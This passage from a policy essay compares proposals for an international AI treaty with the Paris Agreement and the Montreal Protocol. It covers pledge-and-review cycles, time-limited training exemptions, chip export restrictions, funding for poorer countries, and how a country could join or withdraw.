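Several writers propose a Paris-style agreement because governments are unlikely to accept common AI limits soon. *Towards A Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons From The Paris Agreement* (2026) argues that imposing goals doesn't increase participation and that complete freedom to set them doesn't produce results. It proposes combining voluntary commitments with peer accountability and shared global goals. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* also uses the Paris Agreement as a model, noting that many scholars praise it for letting countries choose their own climate targets.

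Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, wants more verification than the Paris Agreement has. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations, she calls for common definitions of advanced models, mandatory incident reporting and independent testing. Technical and political bodies would regularly strengthen the rules, and the political bodies could impose consequences on those that ignored them. This system would be much stronger than the Paris Agreement, so it might lose the broad participation that makes Paris attractive.

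The record of pledge and review is a reason for caution. Paris pledges became clearer but barely improved in the latest round, and AI companies already set their own thresholds under the Seoul commitments. The White House accord has similar weaknesses. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney quoted in Nautilus, objects that companies can define safety on their own terms. Luiza Jarovsky, who studies AI policy, notes that the accord does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure them.

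Making targets binding is not enough either. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris, What Future AI Summits Must Learn From Climate Change* recalls that many countries missed their Kyoto targets and that the United States never ratified the treaty. Pledges are therefore still worth having for companies and governments that would reject a common limit, provided outsiders can compare them. An agreement among companies could include this clause:

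> Every six months, each company publishes its safety commitments in a common format. Independent evaluators report which commitments it met, missed or weakened.

A five-year cycle like the Paris Agreement's would be far too slow, since it would span fifteen doublings at the rate in the earlier example. But with shorter cycles, companies might spend more time preparing reports than improving safeguards.

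### Time-limited exemptions

The contrast between methyl bromide's critical-use exemptions, which governments had to keep renewing, and its open-ended quarantine exemption is directly relevant to AI treaties.

The MIRI draft allows exemptions for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, and these can cover training runs above the usual limit. The technical body would supervise the larger runs, and either member of the executive council could veto an exemption. But the draft's article on training sets no expiry date, so these exemptions could come to resemble the Montreal Protocol's exemption for quarantine.

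AI also makes it harder to check that an exempt activity has stayed within its purpose. A regulator can inspect a strawberry farm for methyl bromide, but a medical model trained on general scientific texts might also help someone design a weapon. An exemption should therefore cover one training run rather than a whole industry:

> An exemption covers one training run for a stated purpose and lapses after 12 months. To renew it, the developer must show that a smaller or more specialised model would not work.

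National regulators could use the same rule in licences. A company could require its own research teams to reapply for permission to use a model without the normal safeguards, although an outside body would be better placed to refuse.

Military computing is likely to be the hardest case. Scher and colleagues expect armed forces and intelligence agencies to resist monitoring, so their proposed treaty allows less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites. This may make the treaty more acceptable to governments, but it weakens verification at some of the places where a secret project would be easiest to hide.

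### Trade restrictions on outsiders

Trade restrictions worked for ozone because countries outside the treaty wanted access to its members' markets. Control of the chip supply offers similar leverage for AI. The MIRI draft would deny non-members AI chips and the equipment to make them, while members could keep using chips under supervision.

Chip controls would work better against small countries than a superpower. If China or the United States stayed out of the treaty, it could make its own chips or persuade allies to supply them. Restrictions would also give countries outside the treaty a reason to build a rival industry, so the pressure to join might weaken over time. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions were most useful once the major producers had joined.

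Taiwan needs special treatment because China and the United States disagree about its status. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the treaty's principles and accept inspections, as it already does for nuclear facilities. The ozone treaty offers another precedent, since its members could exempt a non-party from trade bans if they found that it was following the rules anyway. An AI clause could combine the two:

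> Parties may not export AI chips or chip-making equipment to a non-party, unless inspectors confirm that it is complying with the treaty's limits.

A government can also restrict access to finished models. In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and the company disabled both, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. This shows that one government can act quickly, but cutting off access doesn't stop other countries from developing their own models.

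Companies could also make safety a condition of trade. A chip maker or cloud provider could refuse to serve developers that reject outside audits. But it would lose sales if its competitors didn't do the same, so governments would probably have to require this of all suppliers.

### Funding for countries with less capacity

Carbon Brief points out that the Montreal Protocol involved small sums compared with climate negotiations. The cost of an AI fund could resemble either, depending on what the fund covers. Training inspectors and setting up test laboratories would probably be affordable. Compensating countries for economic growth they might have gained from more powerful AI could cost far more, and nobody could reliably calculate the lost growth.

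Access to safe AI may therefore be a better incentive than cash. Miotti's draft commits governments to share the benefits of safe systems but leaves the details to later talks. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to computing for permitted uses. In their draft, members of the executive council would fund the treaty's regular budget, so poorer countries would not have to pay for inspections.

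> The fund pays developing countries' agreed costs of inspection and testing. It also guarantees them a minimum amount of computing time on approved models.

Small companies have a similar problem because an audit costs them more relative to their revenue. A national regulator could charge large developers a fee and use it to subsidise tests for small ones. The subsidy would matter less under laws like California's, which apply some duties only to companies with high revenue.

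### How could an AI treaty start, and how could a country leave?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for their proposed treaty. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher calls the Montreal Protocol an interesting precedent but warns against concluding that an AI treaty would be routine. The precedents show only that states have done somewhat similar things before.

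The MIRI draft also sketches a gradual route. The United States and China would issue a joint declaration, then exchange confidential information and notify each other of large training runs before accepting limits. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) similarly favours a framework convention with a wide scope and specific duties on issues where states already agree. Governments also developed the ozone treaties in stages, adopting a framework convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later.

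Countries can also act before a treaty exists. Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden and the United States regulated ozone-depleting chemicals before the global agreement, according to *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol*. National AI laws could likewise test rules that a treaty might later adopt.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) argues that lasting international rules more often follow a major failure than foresight. It cites the nuclear safety norms agreed after Chernobyl and the banking rules that followed the 2007–08 financial crisis. The AI incidents of 2026 have so far led to stricter company practices and a voluntary accord. A worse incident might lead to a treaty, but relying on such an incident would be dangerous if the damage could not be reversed.

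The United States and China could start without trusting each other. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, because restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is also constrained. This need for confidence makes early enforcement more important than it was for ozone. Governments took several years to negotiate the Montreal Protocol's non-compliance procedure (Stimson Center, *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace*). An AI treaty would need inspections and penalties as soon as its limits applied.

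The drafts disagree about how easily a country should be able to leave. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice, during which the country must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Even after leaving, it could face sanctions, cyberattacks or military strikes if it tried to develop superintelligence. These measures go far beyond the ozone treaty's trade restrictions and could start a conflict.

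Finke recommends four months' notice instead, so that members can respond if an outsider starts building a large data centre. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could let the outsider catch up while members were still bound. But four months' notice would also let a member resume development after one doubling in the earlier example, compared with three under the MIRI draft. A longer notice period gives the other members more time to react but also gives a government that has already decided to leave more reason to cheat while it waits.
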